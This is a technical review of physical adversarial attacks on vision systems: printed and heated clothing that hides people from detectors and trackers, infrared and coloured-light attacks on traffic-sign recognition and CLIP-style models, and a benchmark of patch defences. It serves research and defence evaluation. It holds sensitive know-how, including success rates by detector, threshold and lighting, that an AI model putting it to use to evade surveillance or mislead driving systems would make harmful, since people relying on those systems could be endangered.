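If α and λ are both 1 and the detector finds the figure in only one of six frames, an ordinary average gives a loss of 0.17 whichever frame it is. The serial loss is 0.06 if the detection comes in the first frame and 0.29 if it comes in the last, after five misses. The search therefore gives the most weight to avoiding detections that would end a long run of misses.

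Huang and colleagues removed this loss to measure its effect. The simulated ASR on YOLO-v5n, a small convolutional detector, fell from 89.85% to 86.35%, averaged over three training runs. The difference is modest, but it is measured on single frames, whereas the loss is meant to produce longer runs of misses.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on whole clips, using a different loss that gives the most weight to the frames where the detector is most confident. They filmed 48 clips of about three seconds for each version of their clothes. When they optimised frames separately instead of as a sequence, the share of missed frames fell from 86.2% to 71.3%. The number of clips in which the detector never found the wearer fell much further, from 19 to two. Optimising over sequences may therefore matter more than AdvSerial's gain of 3.5 points suggests.

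### Results in rendered scenes

The controls come from rendered figures placed in photographs from roadside cameras. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, YOLO-v2 missed 16.95% of figures in plain white, 14.29% in a random pattern and 13.33% in plain grey. With an AdvSerial pattern computed on YOLO-v2, it missed 89.71%. The computed pattern accounts for about 73 percentage points of that rate, even when compared with plain white, the control that YOLO-v2 missed most often.

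The rate was the same at an IoU threshold of 0.1, so the detector had missed these people rather than drawn inaccurate boxes around them. At a threshold of 0.9, even plain white clothing counted as evading YOLO-v2 in 98.86% of cases, because the detector's boxes are rarely that exact.

The next table compares AdvSerial with older patterns, all computed on YOLO-v2. The last three columns give the share of people that newer detectors still found:

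| Pattern | ASR on YOLO-v2 | Found by YOLO-v8n | Found by YOLO-v10n | Found by YOLO-v12n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 52.57% | 92.00% | 96.65% | 95.43% |
| AdvTexture | 40.00% | 96.95% | 94.64% | 97.14% |
| NatPatch | 69.14% | 98.29% | 96.97% | 98.29% |
| AdvReal | 54.10% | 82.86% | 85.88% | 92.57% |
| AdvSerial | 89.71% | 63.81% | 67.05% | 92.38% |

AdvSerial had an advantage in this comparison. Huang and colleagues computed it using backgrounds from the same collection of roadside footage as the test scenes, though not the same pictures. They used the other patterns as their designers had made them.

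Even so, AdvSerial transferred poorly to the newest model, YOLO-v12n, which has attention layers in its backbone. YOLO-v12n found 92.38% of people wearing AdvSerial, practically the same as with AdvReal. Most of the older patterns had little effect on any of the three newer detectors. There is no figure for plain clothes on these models, but they found up to 98.29% of people in the older patterns, so AdvSerial may have lowered YOLO-v12n's detection rate by only about six percentage points.

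An attacker would be unlikely to use YOLO-v2, from 2017, to prepare an attack on YOLO-v12, from 2025. Huang and colleagues did not compute a pattern on YOLO-v12n, so its resistance to a direct attack is unknown. One model is also not enough evidence to attribute the result to its attention layers.

### Results with real garments

In the main physical test, Huang and colleagues computed the pattern on YOLO-v5n and compared 525 photographs of people wearing it with 525 of people without it. The detector's confidence fell below the threshold of 0.5 in 392 of the 525 photographs with the pattern, which they report as an ASR of 74.8%. Mean confidence dropped from 84.30% to 39.38%. The ASR is 15 points lower than in the simulation on the same model, a moderate loss for a pattern that has to still work after printing and folding and through a real lens.

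The threshold affects the result considerably. With the pattern, confidence scores were spread between 0 and 0.6, so a system that reports people from 0.3 upwards would recover some of the 392 but also raise more false alarms. Wojke and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 when they tested Deep SORT.

A further test used ten videos, five indoors and five outdoors, in which people stood, turned, swung their arms, walked, ran and crept. YOLO-v5n detected people in plain clothing in every frame. When they wore AdvSerial clothing, it detected them in 8.73% of frames when they stood still and 35.63% when they walked. Huang and colleagues attribute the higher rate for walking to the moving limbs, which hide parts of the pattern and show the detector more of the body's shape. AdvTexture clothing worked just as well on people standing still, but the detection rate was 53.28% when they walked.

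None of these garments had a printed random pattern. The closest substitute is NatPatch, a computed but weaker pattern. The detector missed people wearing it in 11% to 27% of frames, depending on the movement. A bold print alone is therefore unlikely to explain AdvSerial's miss rate of 64% to 92%.

A tracker picks up the wearer sooner if they are walking than if they are standing still. If misses were random, someone walking in AdvSerial would give Deep SORT the three consecutive detections it needs after about 33 frames on average, or 1.3 seconds at this camera's 25 frames per second. Someone standing still would remain untracked for over a minute. These times are only a rough guide, but walking gives the system far more opportunities to pick up the wearer.

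At 3 metres, the patterns hid people from YOLO-v2 and YOLO-v3 at most angles, but the attack success rate dropped close to zero in a few views from behind. In the walks from 5 to 30 metres, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR remained more reliable than the YOLO models at close range.

The choice of target makes the attack look stronger than it is. YOLO-v5n is the smallest version of a model from 2020 and needs about 8 billion arithmetic operations per picture, compared with 180 billion for Faster R-CNN. Huang and colleagues write that detectors that use more computation generally resist attacks better. Small models are common on cheap hardware, so the result is relevant to some installations, but it is weak evidence of how the attack would work against a large, recent detector running on a server.

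### From missed frames to lost tracks

Huang and colleagues then tested four trackers on simulated video. The trackers require different things from a detector. Deep SORT, which matches boxes by position and appearance, accepts only boxes above a fixed confidence threshold.

*ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the low-confidence boxes that other trackers discard. It first matches high-confidence boxes to existing tracks. It then compares the remaining tracks with the low-confidence boxes, using only the overlap between each box and the track's predicted position. If a person walks behind a car and the detector's confidence drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the track can continue.

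*Quasi-Dense Similarity Learning for Multiple Object Tracking* (Pang, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) describes QDTrack, which tracks objects by their appearance and has no model of motion. QDTrack learns features that distinguish one object from another, then matches each object to the most similar one in recent frames. It needs a detector to propose the objects.

*SiamRPN++* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) starts with a picture of the target, usually taken from the first frame. In each later frame, the network compares that picture with a search area and picks the most similar place. The tracking does not depend on whether a detector would classify the target as a person.

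The table gives the failure rate, apparently the share of frames in which the tracker had lost the person, and the longest gap in frames:

| Tracker | Failure rate without pattern | Failure rate with AdvSerial | Longest gap without pattern | Longest gap with AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 8.46% | 89.46% | 8 | 47 |
| Deep SORT | 7.69% | 56.72% | 10 | 74 |
| QDTrack | 14.62% | 29.23% | 13 | 13 |
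| SiamRPN++ | 4.62% | 6.15% | 6 | 8 |

ByteTrack did worst, which seems odd because its second round is meant to recover people with low confidence scores. Huang and colleagues think that AdvSerial pushed the scores too low even for that round. Another likely reason is that the second round can only extend existing tracks, and ByteTrack starts new ones only from high-confidence boxes, which by default means those above 0.6. A person who wears the pattern from the moment they enter may therefore never get a track. Deep SORT, with the threshold of 0.3 from its own tests, could start a track from much weaker boxes. Huang and colleagues do not report the thresholds they used, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

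Huang and colleagues attribute QDTrack's lower failure rate to its use of information from earlier frames, but the detector could be just as important. Pang and colleagues built QDTrack on Faster R-CNN, and patterns made for YOLO models often transfer badly to it. Huang and colleagues do not name the detector behind each tracker, so readers cannot separate the two effects without a test that runs all three detection-based trackers on the same boxes. AdvReal, a pattern with no loss over successive frames, disturbed QDTrack more, with a failure rate of 36.92%.

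The pattern hardly affected SiamRPN++, but this tracker has an easier task because somebody has to mark the target first. Once a guard selects a person on the screen, this kind of tracker can keep following them despite the pattern. But if the system relies on a detector for the first box, the tracker never starts following a person whom the pattern hides from the detector.

### Whether missed frames amount to system failure

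Huang and colleagues conclude that sustained misses lead directly to the failure of real surveillance systems. Their results for ByteTrack and Deep SORT support this for systems that start tracks from the output of a vulnerable detector. But they ran the trackers only on simulated video, so the claim goes further than the evidence. In the physical trial they counted pictures and did not report on tracks or alarms. Dela Cruz and colleagues propose five stages for testing attacks, from digital pictures up to systems that combine visible and thermal cameras. The third stage varies distances and conditions, and the fourth tests tracking over time. AdvSerial reached the third stage with real garments, but the fourth only in simulation.

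At a simulated junction with the camera 4.5 metres up, YOLO-v2's longest run of misses had a median of about 11 frames and a maximum of about 29. In their designers' tests, Deep SORT and ByteTrack kept a lost track for 30 frames. None of those runs would have been long enough to delete an established track, so the main danger is a wearer the system has not yet started tracking. Longer gaps in the tracking table are still possible, since scattered detections may not be enough to start a new track.

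The two measures differ widely in the clips that Zhou and colleagues filmed with real clothes. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames but detected them at least once in 29 of the 48 clips, each only about three seconds long. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a 180-frame clip with no detections would be practically impossible, but there were 19. The pattern evidently worked throughout some clips and failed repeatedly in others, so an average over frames describes neither kind well. One detection may not trigger an alarm, however, so the share of wearers who would escape notice could be higher than 19 in 48.

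In research on self-driving cars, a high miss rate in the detector was not enough to make the whole system fail. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested published attacks on stop-sign detection in a complete driving system, and none of them caused a traffic violation. However, a new attack designed around the whole system, including the stages after detection, raised the violation rate by about 70%.

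Combining evidence over time is the obvious countermeasure, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that heavy smoothing across frames could defeat AdvSerial. They tested Sparse4D-v3, a driving system that combines several cameras and earlier frames. AdvSerial raised its miss rate from 36.01% to 65.84%, so combining frames gave this system limited protection. The pattern from the 2019 T-shirt raised it to almost the same level, 64.61%, so it is doubtful that AdvSerial's loss over successive frames caused the increase.

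A tracker can also fail when the detector misses very little, and a count of missed people would not include such failures. Jia and colleagues made a detector replace an object's box with one shifted slightly to the side, so that the tracker followed the false box in the wrong direction. In digitally altered driving footage, three frames were enough for a success rate of nearly 100%, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only erased the box. *PapMOT* (2025) describes a printable patch that creates a false box overlapping the wearer's own. The tracker may then assign the wearer's identity to the false box.

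## Light, darkness and infrared

A surveillance camera also has to work at night and in bad weather. Darkness can make a detector miss people even without an attack, and it can change how well a printed pattern works. An attacker can also shine light on an object instead of printing a pattern.

### Darkness and bad weather

Huang and colleagues simulated five kinds of weather for AdvSerial, the clothing they tested with an overhead camera. They tested each pattern on 3,600 images of a person 8 to 12 metres away, seen from eight sides with the camera tilted down 60 degrees. The table shows the results for the pattern computed on Deformable DETR. The last column is the share of people the pattern hid, out of those the detector would otherwise have found, assuming the pattern did not help it find anyone.

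| Weather | Missed without pattern | Missed with pattern | Added by pattern | Share of detectable people hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.56% | 45.83% | 40.3 points | 43% |
| Clear night | 30.56% | 76.39% | 45.8 points | 66% |
| Hard rain | 6.94% | 36.11% | 29.2 points | 31% |
| Fog | 26.39% | 79.17% | 52.8 points | 72% |
| Fog and rain | 13.89% | 79.17% | 65.3 points | 76% |

With the pattern, the detector's miss rate was about 31 percentage points higher at night than on the sunny day. Darkness alone accounts for 25 of those points, because the miss rate rose by that much at night even without the pattern. But the pattern was also more effective at night, when it hid 66% of the people the detector could otherwise find, compared with 43% by day.

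One possible reason is that the detector is less confident in the dark. If a person scores 0.9 by day and 0.7 at night, a pattern that lowers the score by 0.3 leaves 0.6 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the person only at night. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that reflections weaken the attack in bright sun, but they tested neither explanation. The effect also varied between patterns. The pattern computed on YOLO-v3 added 24 points by day and 44 at night, while the one from Faster R-CNN added 27 by day and 24 at night.

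These rates are less exact than they look. Each kind of weather has 720 images, yet nearly all the rates are whole multiples of 1/72, so many of the images may be close to duplicates. If only 72 views are independent, chance could move a rate by about ten percentage points. Huang and colleagues do not state which detector produced the rates, although their sample images show YOLO-v5. They also did not test an ordinary bold print as a control.

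The choice of simulator may matter even more. In the same researchers' camera-tilt test, AdvSerial hid nearly everyone at tilts of up to 60 degrees, in simulated light of 10,000 to 20,000 lux. (Lux measures the light that falls on a surface, and a well-lit office has about 500.) In the weather test, at the same tilt and a similar distance, no AdvSerial pattern hid more than 46% of people on the sunny day.

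Poor light had a similar effect in their real-camera trial, where it cut 2 to 5 metres off the range at which unattacked detectors worked reliably. AdvSerial shortened the range further, especially for the YOLO models.

Zheng and colleagues found the same tendency with printed patches, which they photographed with a phone at five light levels for their benchmark of defences. As the light grew stronger, the patches did less harm and the defences worked better. However, all 540 frames contained a patch, so the detector may simply have detected people better in good light. They number the light levels from 1 to 5 without giving lux, so it is impossible to tell whether the brightest was closer to an office or to a sunny street. Either way, better lighting at an entrance should help the detector with or without an attack.

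Neither study describes testing the usual night mode of surveillance cameras, in which the camera lights the scene with near-infrared lamps and records in black and white. Many dyes that differ in colour reflect near-infrared light about equally, so a printed pattern could lose much of its contrast. A pattern that works under street lamps might therefore fail in this mode, but that needs testing.

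### Projectors, lasers and shadows

Attacks with light are nearly as old as printed patches. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list eight, published between 2018 and 2022. Five targeted image classifiers, three targeted traffic-sign recognition, and none targeted person detectors.

The early attacks used projectors, which can cast almost any image onto an object. *SLAP* (2021) projected images onto stop signs. *Adversarial Laser Beam* (2021) used a single beam of light, and *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) used only a shadow. An attacker has far fewer choices to optimise with a beam or a shadow than with a projected image. Passers-by can see all of these attacks, though a shadow hardly attracts notice.

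Attackers can also use near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many camera sensors detect. *Invisible Mask* (2018) used it against face recognition, and *Invisible Reflections* (2024) pointed infrared lasers at traffic signs. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier infrared attacks could make a model err but could not control which wrong answer it gave.

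### Near-infrared patterns on traffic signs

Zimmer and colleagues projected patterns of near-infrared light onto traffic signs. Some patterns were meant to turn one sign into another, for example a stop sign into a speed limit, and others to make a detector miss the sign. For the hiding attack, they searched for a pattern that lowers

L = maxᵢ fᵢ(x) − τ

Here fᵢ(x) is the detector's confidence that picture x shows a sign of class i, and τ is the threshold for reporting a sign. When L falls below zero, no class reaches the threshold, so the detector doesn't report the sign. The search is black-box and needs only the model's output scores.

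To simulate the light, they measured how it changes a photograph:

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c · VIS_r

VIS_c is the brightness of colour channel c (red, green or blue) in ordinary light, VIS_r is the brightness of the red channel in the same light, and IR_c is the brightness of channel c once the infrared light is added. The factor ρ_c is largest for red. It shrinks as the surroundings get brighter, because a lamp of fixed power then supplies a smaller share of the light that reaches the camera.

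Daylight limits the attack. In simulation, the patterns caused signs with higher speed limits to be classified as the lowest limit in 96.1% of cases at 10 lux and 92.5% at 2,000 lux, but in only 41.1% at 4,000 lux. Hiding a sign from Faster R-CNN took an average of 5 queries to the model at 10 lux and 596 at 5,000 lux. Open daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux and can reach about 100,000 in direct sun.

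Zimmer and colleagues ran the physical tests at about 1,000 lux in a basement and a car park, with ten patterns for each goal. Every pattern worked indoors, and the success rate outdoors was 80% to 100%, with all ten hiding patterns making the detector miss the sign. When they drove past with a camera, the hiding attack succeeded in 79.8% of frames at 10 km/h and 85.7% at 30 km/h. The models read the signs correctly under plain infrared light, so the pattern caused the errors, not the extra brightness.

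The only ViT tested was a Swin classifier. In simulation at 10 lux, patterns computed on Swin fooled it in 97.1% of cases, compared with 95.2% to 97.6% for three convolutional networks attacked in the same way. Patterns computed on the convolutional networks fooled Swin in 56% to 69% of cases. The ViT gave no protection here, although it classified cropped signs and was not a detector.

The attack assumes a camera without an infrared-blocking filter, which would remove the pattern before it reaches the sensor. Zimmer and colleagues consider filters impractical for cars because of their cost and because they reduce the camera's night vision. Many surveillance cameras have a movable filter that covers the sensor by day and moves aside after dark. These cameras would be protected during the day but exposed to infrared light at night, when the surroundings are dim and the attack is strongest.

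### Detecting the infrared pattern

Existing defences, such as smoothing the picture or adversarial training, reduced the simulated attack's success only from 95% to between 62% and 68%. Zimmer and colleagues therefore built a detector for the attack. It uses Segment Anything, a segmentation model with a ViT backbone, to count the separate shapes on the sign, and raises an alarm if there are too many. A traffic sign normally has few shapes, and the projected pattern adds more.

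The detector reached an F1 score of 99% on pictures from a stationary camera and 85% on pictures from the moving car. F1, which combines precision and recall, is a poor guide here because attacked pictures far outnumbered clean ones. The stationary set had 400 attacked pictures and 54 clean ones, and the moving set had 1,158 and 476. A detector that raised an alarm for every picture would have F1 scores of 94% and 83%.

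The error rates are clearer evidence that the method works. With the stationary camera, it detected 98% of the attacked pictures and raised no false alarms. From the moving car, it detected 75% and raised false alarms for about 3% of clean pictures. But Zimmer and colleagues chose the alarm threshold using the same pictures, and it differed greatly between the two sets (22 shapes and 9), so the results on new footage could be worse. They also don't report testing an adaptive attack that tries to use fewer shapes.

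They did not test person detection in surveillance. Their patterns stayed aligned with a stationary sign, but a pedestrian would walk out of the light or turn within it. The defence would not work directly in surveillance either, because a street scene contains many shapes even without an attack.

### Coloured light and vision-language models

In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used visible light to attack models that connect pictures with text. One such model is CLIP, which turns a picture and each of several candidate labels into vectors and chooses the label whose vector is most similar to the picture's. All four versions of CLIP in the study use a ViT to encode the picture.

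The attack adds a single coloured triangle to each picture. A search varies its position, size, shape and colour to lower

L = log( p(t | x) + ε ) − H(p)

where p(t | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label t for the altered picture x, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. H(p) is the entropy of all the probabilities, which is high when the model spreads them over many labels. The search therefore looks for a triangle that makes the correct label unlikely and the model undecided.

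Zhao and colleagues tested 300 COCO photographs with 80 possible labels and compared their triangle with three earlier attacks. One adds a spot of natural-looking light, one adds a shadow, and the third, from 2025, changes the lighting of the scene. The table gives the share of pictures that each model labelled correctly:

| Image encoder | No attack | Light spot | Shadow | Changed lighting | Coloured triangle |
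|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 94% | 84% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 97% | 82% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 97% | 95% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 93% | 79% | 51% | 11% |

The triangle fits inside a circle whose radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so it covers no more than about 5% of the picture. The damage is large for such a small area, but testing a random triangle of the same size would show how much of the damage comes from the search. The comparison also does not include a convolutional image encoder, so it does not show that ViTs are especially sensitive to coloured light.

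The altered pictures also misled larger models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68% of questions correctly without the attack and 24% with it, as judged by GPT-4. For OpenFlamingo, the figure fell from 45% to 3%. Zhao and colleagues computed the triangles using the image encoders in these models, so the results do not measure how well the attack transfers to a model with a different encoder.

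Real light may reproduce only part of this effect. The simulation appears to blend the triangle's colour equally with the image beneath it. Blending blue into a white wall lowers the wall's red and green values, but shining a blue lamp on the wall only adds light. In the physical test, the researchers lit household objects and filmed them for 5 to 7 seconds at a time. They show frames in which the models failed and give a success rate for each example, but no overall rate for a stated number of objects. OpenAI CLIP was the most affected model in simulation but among the harder ones to fool with real light.

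An infrared-blocking filter would not stop this attack, because the light is visible. Strong daylight would probably weaken it, but Zhao and colleagues report no light levels or outdoor tests. They tested models on naming objects, describing scenes and answering questions, but not on detecting people in surveillance.

### Clothing against visible and thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that people and objects give off, at much longer wavelengths than near-infrared light. It works in complete darkness, and printed colours hardly show in its pictures. Adding one to an ordinary camera should therefore help both at night and against adversarial patterns printed on clothing.

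Researchers have attacked thermal person detectors since at least 2021, first with small bulbs and later with clothing. Hiding from visible-light and thermal cameras at once is harder, because the same garment has to mislead the detector in both colour and heat.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, made a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on its heating. Within 50 seconds, a coloured pattern appears and warm areas change the thermal image. Unlike a printed pattern, which is always visible, the shirt would not look odd to a guard who saw the wearer before the heating was switched on.

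In digital tests, they counted the share of people detected without the pattern whom the detector lost once they added it. The visible and thermal tests used different collections of pictures:

| Detector | Lost in visible pictures | Lost in thermal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54.4% | 85.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 49.9% | 88.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.8% | 83.3% |
| DETR, a transformer detector | 38.4% | 80.2% |

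DETR lost the fewest people in both thermal and visible pictures, but it beat Faster R-CNN by only 3 points in the thermal pictures and 8 in the visible ones. The attack's visible pattern was much weaker than its thermal one. If YOLOv5's misses in thermal and visible pictures were independent, both versions would miss the same person only 44% of the time.

Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% with real shirts in places such as a street, a lift and a shopping centre. That is well above the digital results for visible-light images. They made shirts only from the ten patterns that did best in digital tests, which may explain part of the difference.

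Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, tested detectors that combine the two cameras. Their shirt and trousers use two materials, and the program decides which one goes where:

Xᵢ = pᵢ · [rᵢ, gᵢ, bᵢ, t_body] + (1 − pᵢ) · [r₀, g₀, b₀, t₀]

Xᵢ describes point i of the clothing by its red, green and blue values and its brightness in the thermal picture. If pᵢ is 1, the point is printed cloth, which can have any colour but shows the body's heat. If pᵢ is 0, the point is a second material with a fixed colour and a different thermal brightness. Each point can help against either the colour camera or the thermal camera, but not both, so the search has to divide the points between the two.

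Five volunteers wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, at times from morning to nightfall and at distances of 2 to 15 metres from the cameras. The cameras took 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal pictures. The table shows how often each detector missed the wearer. Early fusion combines the two pictures before detection, mid fusion combines their features, and late fusion combines the finished detections. The last two columns show results for separate detectors, one for each camera.

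| Clothing | Early fusion | Mid fusion | Late fusion | YOLOv11, visible | YOLOv11, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Random two-material pattern | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| Earlier patch for both cameras | 33.4% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 21.0% | 22.2% |
| Computed two-material pattern | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

The random pattern made almost no difference, so the computed design accounts for nearly all of the added misses, about 57 percentage points on average. This control is stronger than those in many tests of printed clothing. The mean success rate was 71.0%, compared with 99.6% in simulation. Zhu and colleagues counted a person as missed below a confidence of 0.6, which favours the attack slightly more than the threshold of 0.5 used in the AdvSerial trial. The results are averaged over all times of day, so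 they cannot show whether the clothes work better after dark.

The only transformer detector tested was Deformable DETR, which was attacked in simulation with patterns computed on other models. Patterns computed on a single type of detector fooled it in 48.6% to 91.8% of cases, and a pattern computed on all the types together fooled it in 99.0%. The attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time against eight defences, including adversarial training and three methods designed for object detectors.

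Keeping the two cameras' detectors separate may still help. If either YOLOv11 model can trigger the alarm, the wearer has to evade both at once. Assuming the two miss rates in the table come from the same moments, both detectors missed the wearer in between 26% and 61% of those moments. With ordinary clothes, both could have missed at most 9.4% of the time, because that was the visible detector's miss rate.

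## Eleven defences that find or remove patches

The two-material clothing still succeeded against eight defences, but such results are hard to compare across papers because each team chooses its own attacks, detectors and settings. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran the same tests on eleven defences. Two are certified, and the other nine are empirical defences that locate the patch and cover it before the detector processes the picture. All eleven target patches, which *PBCAT* (Li, 2025) describes as the simplest kind of physical attack.

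Zheng and colleagues computed 94 patches with 13 attack methods on 11 detectors, ten of them convolutional and one a transformer. They pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs to make 94,000 pictures. Most of the methods are hiding attacks, which put a copy of the patch on every person. The others are appearing attacks, which make a detector report people who are not there. The main tests used white-box attacks that ignored the defence, so the results show how well a defence works against an attacker who does not expect it.

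### Smoothing, segmenting, detecting and reconstructing

The oldest of the nine is LGS, from Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*. Early patches looked like coloured noise, with abrupt changes from pixel to pixel. LGS measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel and scales the result to a value g between 0 and 1. It then divides the picture into small overlapping windows and sets g to zero wherever a window's average is low. Finally, it darkens what remains:

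T(x) = x · (1 − λg(x))

Here x is the picture and λ sets the strength. If λ is 2, a pixel with g = 0.3 keeps 40% of its brightness, while a pixel with g = 0 does not change. In the original tests, a patch covering 2% of the picture lowered the accuracy of Inception v3, a convolutional classifier, from 75.61% to 11.00%, and LGS raised it back to 70.90%. Most newer patches are smooth, because their makers penalise total variation, so Zheng and colleagues changed LGS to cover the suspicious areas completely instead of darkening them. The benchmark score for LGS is for this altered version.

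SAC, which Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, introduced, trains a segmentation network to decide for each pixel whether it belongs to a patch. Adversarial training then teaches the network to find patterns computed to fool it. The next step fills gaps in the result. SAC tries squares of several sizes in every position, and covers a square completely if

d(M, S) / s² ≤ γ

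M is the set of pixels the network marked, S is the square, s is the length of its side and d is the number of pixels in which M and S differ. Suppose the network marks 8,000 of the 10,000 pixels in a square patch and nothing else. M and S then differ in 2,000 pixels, or 20% of the square, so SAC covers the whole patch if γ is at least 0.2. This step is guaranteed to work only for square patches of an expected size, and only if the network's errors stay below γ.

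PAD does not learn from examples of patches. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, use two properties that they expect any patch to have. Neighbouring regions of a photograph usually resemble each other, so one region gives information about the next, whereas a patch has little to do with its surroundings. PAD measures this as mutual information:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the pixel values in region A, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains once region B is known. PAD also resaves the picture at several levels of JPEG compression, because an area from another source tends to change by a different amount than the rest. It combines the two measurements into a map of suspicious areas. Segment Anything, the segmentation model that Zimmer and colleagues used against infrared patterns, then divides the picture into regions, and PAD blacks out every region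 that is at least half suspicious.

*NAPGuard* (Wu, 2024) treats patches as a kind of object. An object detector trained on pictures of patches draws a box around each one, and the defence covers the box. The paper focuses on patches that resemble ordinary images, such as a picture of a dog. These are hard to detect because they look harmless and can depict anything.

NutNet, introduced in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), splits the picture into blocks and passes each through an autoencoder, a generative model that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder is trained so that it can rebuild only ordinary image content, so a block that comes out very different from the original probably contains part of a patch. NutNet covers such blocks in grey.

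### Accuracy, worst cases and speed

The table gives the AP for people averaged over the hiding attacks and detectors, the lowest AP for any one combination of attack and detector, and the AP on pictures without patches.

| Defence | How it finds the patch | Mean AP under attack | Lowest AP | AP without patches | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 | – | 92.70 | – |
| NutNet | Poor reconstruction | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 71 ms |
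| PAD | Mismatch with surroundings | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 459 ms |
| LGS, altered | Sharp changes in brightness | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 832 ms |
| Ad-YOLO | YOLOv2 with an added "patch" class | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 62 ms |
| SAC | Trained segmentation | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 44 ms |
| Jedi | High entropy (dense, irregular detail) | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 s |
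| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 417 ms |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model guided by text | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12.2 s |

The three best defences are within 0.6 points of each other on average and recover about three quarters of the AP lost to the patches. Their lowest scores differ much more. An attacker can choose the patch that works best, so NutNet's lowest score of 55.79 is a better guide for an operator than its average of 76.53. For eight of the nine defences, the lowest score came from DDETR, the one transformer detector. Without patches, DDETR has an AP of 92.23, close to the average, so its low scores are due to the patches rather than an existing weakness.

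A defence can also make a detector less accurate during an attack. Under attack, YOLOv7 had an AP of 65.14 without a defence, 63.66 with NutNet and 56.53 with DIFFender. On images without patches, NutNet lowered YOLOv7's AP from 95.58 to 87.20 because it tends to misclassify parts of the background as patches. An operator with a fairly robust detector could therefore be worse off using even the defence that did best overall.

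Several of the defences are too slow for live video. At 25 frames per second, a defence has 40 milliseconds to process each frame. A camera would record about 750 frames while PAD processes one. SAC comes close to keeping up, and NutNet, at 71 milliseconds per frame, could process every second frame. That time probably includes the detector's own work, since Lin and colleagues report that NutNet adds only 8% to a detector's running time. *AntiStyler*, a newer defence that masks pixels with a "random" style, is meant to be faster and to do less damage to ordinary pictures.

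PAD and NutNet removed all the false people that an appearing attack produced on each of six detectors. Ad-YOLO hardly helped against this attack and sometimes made the results worse, because it often classified the patch as a person instead of a patch.

### Finding the patch and protecting the person

Some earlier studies judged a defence by how accurately it located patches. Zheng and colleagues measured this accuracy as the overlap (IoU) between the covered area and the true patch, and found it a poor guide to protection. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them.

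With a patch from the AdvTexture method, the area NAPGuard covered overlapped more with the patch than NutNet's did (49% versus 44%), but the AP for detecting people was lower with NAPGuard (68.20 versus 80.16).

Two very different mistakes can have the same overlap score. If a patch has 10,000 pixels, a defence that covers all of it and 10,000 pixels of background has an IoU of 0.5, and so does one that covers half of the patch and no background. The first removes the whole pattern, while the second leaves 5,000 pixels that may still mislead the detector. Covering too much is also a problem if the extra area contains people. Even a perfect mask leaves a black square on the person's body, which may be why the defences protected people less well against large patches, even though they found those patches more easily.

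### Why natural-looking patches escape

Most defences did little against two attacks that use generative models to make patches resembling dogs. The table shows how many points of AP four defences restored against these and against T-SEA, an attack whose patches look artificial:

| Defence | T-SEA, artificial | GNAP, dog | DM-NAP, dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP without defence | 36.57 | 73.48 | 71.23 |
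| SAC | +12.22 | −0.01 | +0.19 |
| NAPGuard | +42.64 | +7.78 | +2.78 |
| PAD | +36.98 | +9.67 | +13.36 |
| NutNet | +31.46 | +7.02 | +10.09 |

The dog patches are also much weaker attacks, so the defences had less lost AP to recover. Assuming the detectors would have reached the average AP of 92.70 without patches, NAPGuard recovered 76% of the loss from T-SEA but only 13% of that from DM-NAP. PAD, which never trained on patches, recovered 66% and 62% respectively. The natural look is therefore mainly a problem for defences that learned from example patches.

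Zheng and colleagues conclude that a trained defence misses a patch when it differs too much from the patches in its training data. The usual explanation was that natural-looking patches are harder to detect because they have less fine, high-frequency detail, but they found little difference in frequency between the dog patches and the artificial patterns. When they compared the features that a neural network extracts from each set of patches, most of the artificial patches resembled each other, while the dog patches were further away.

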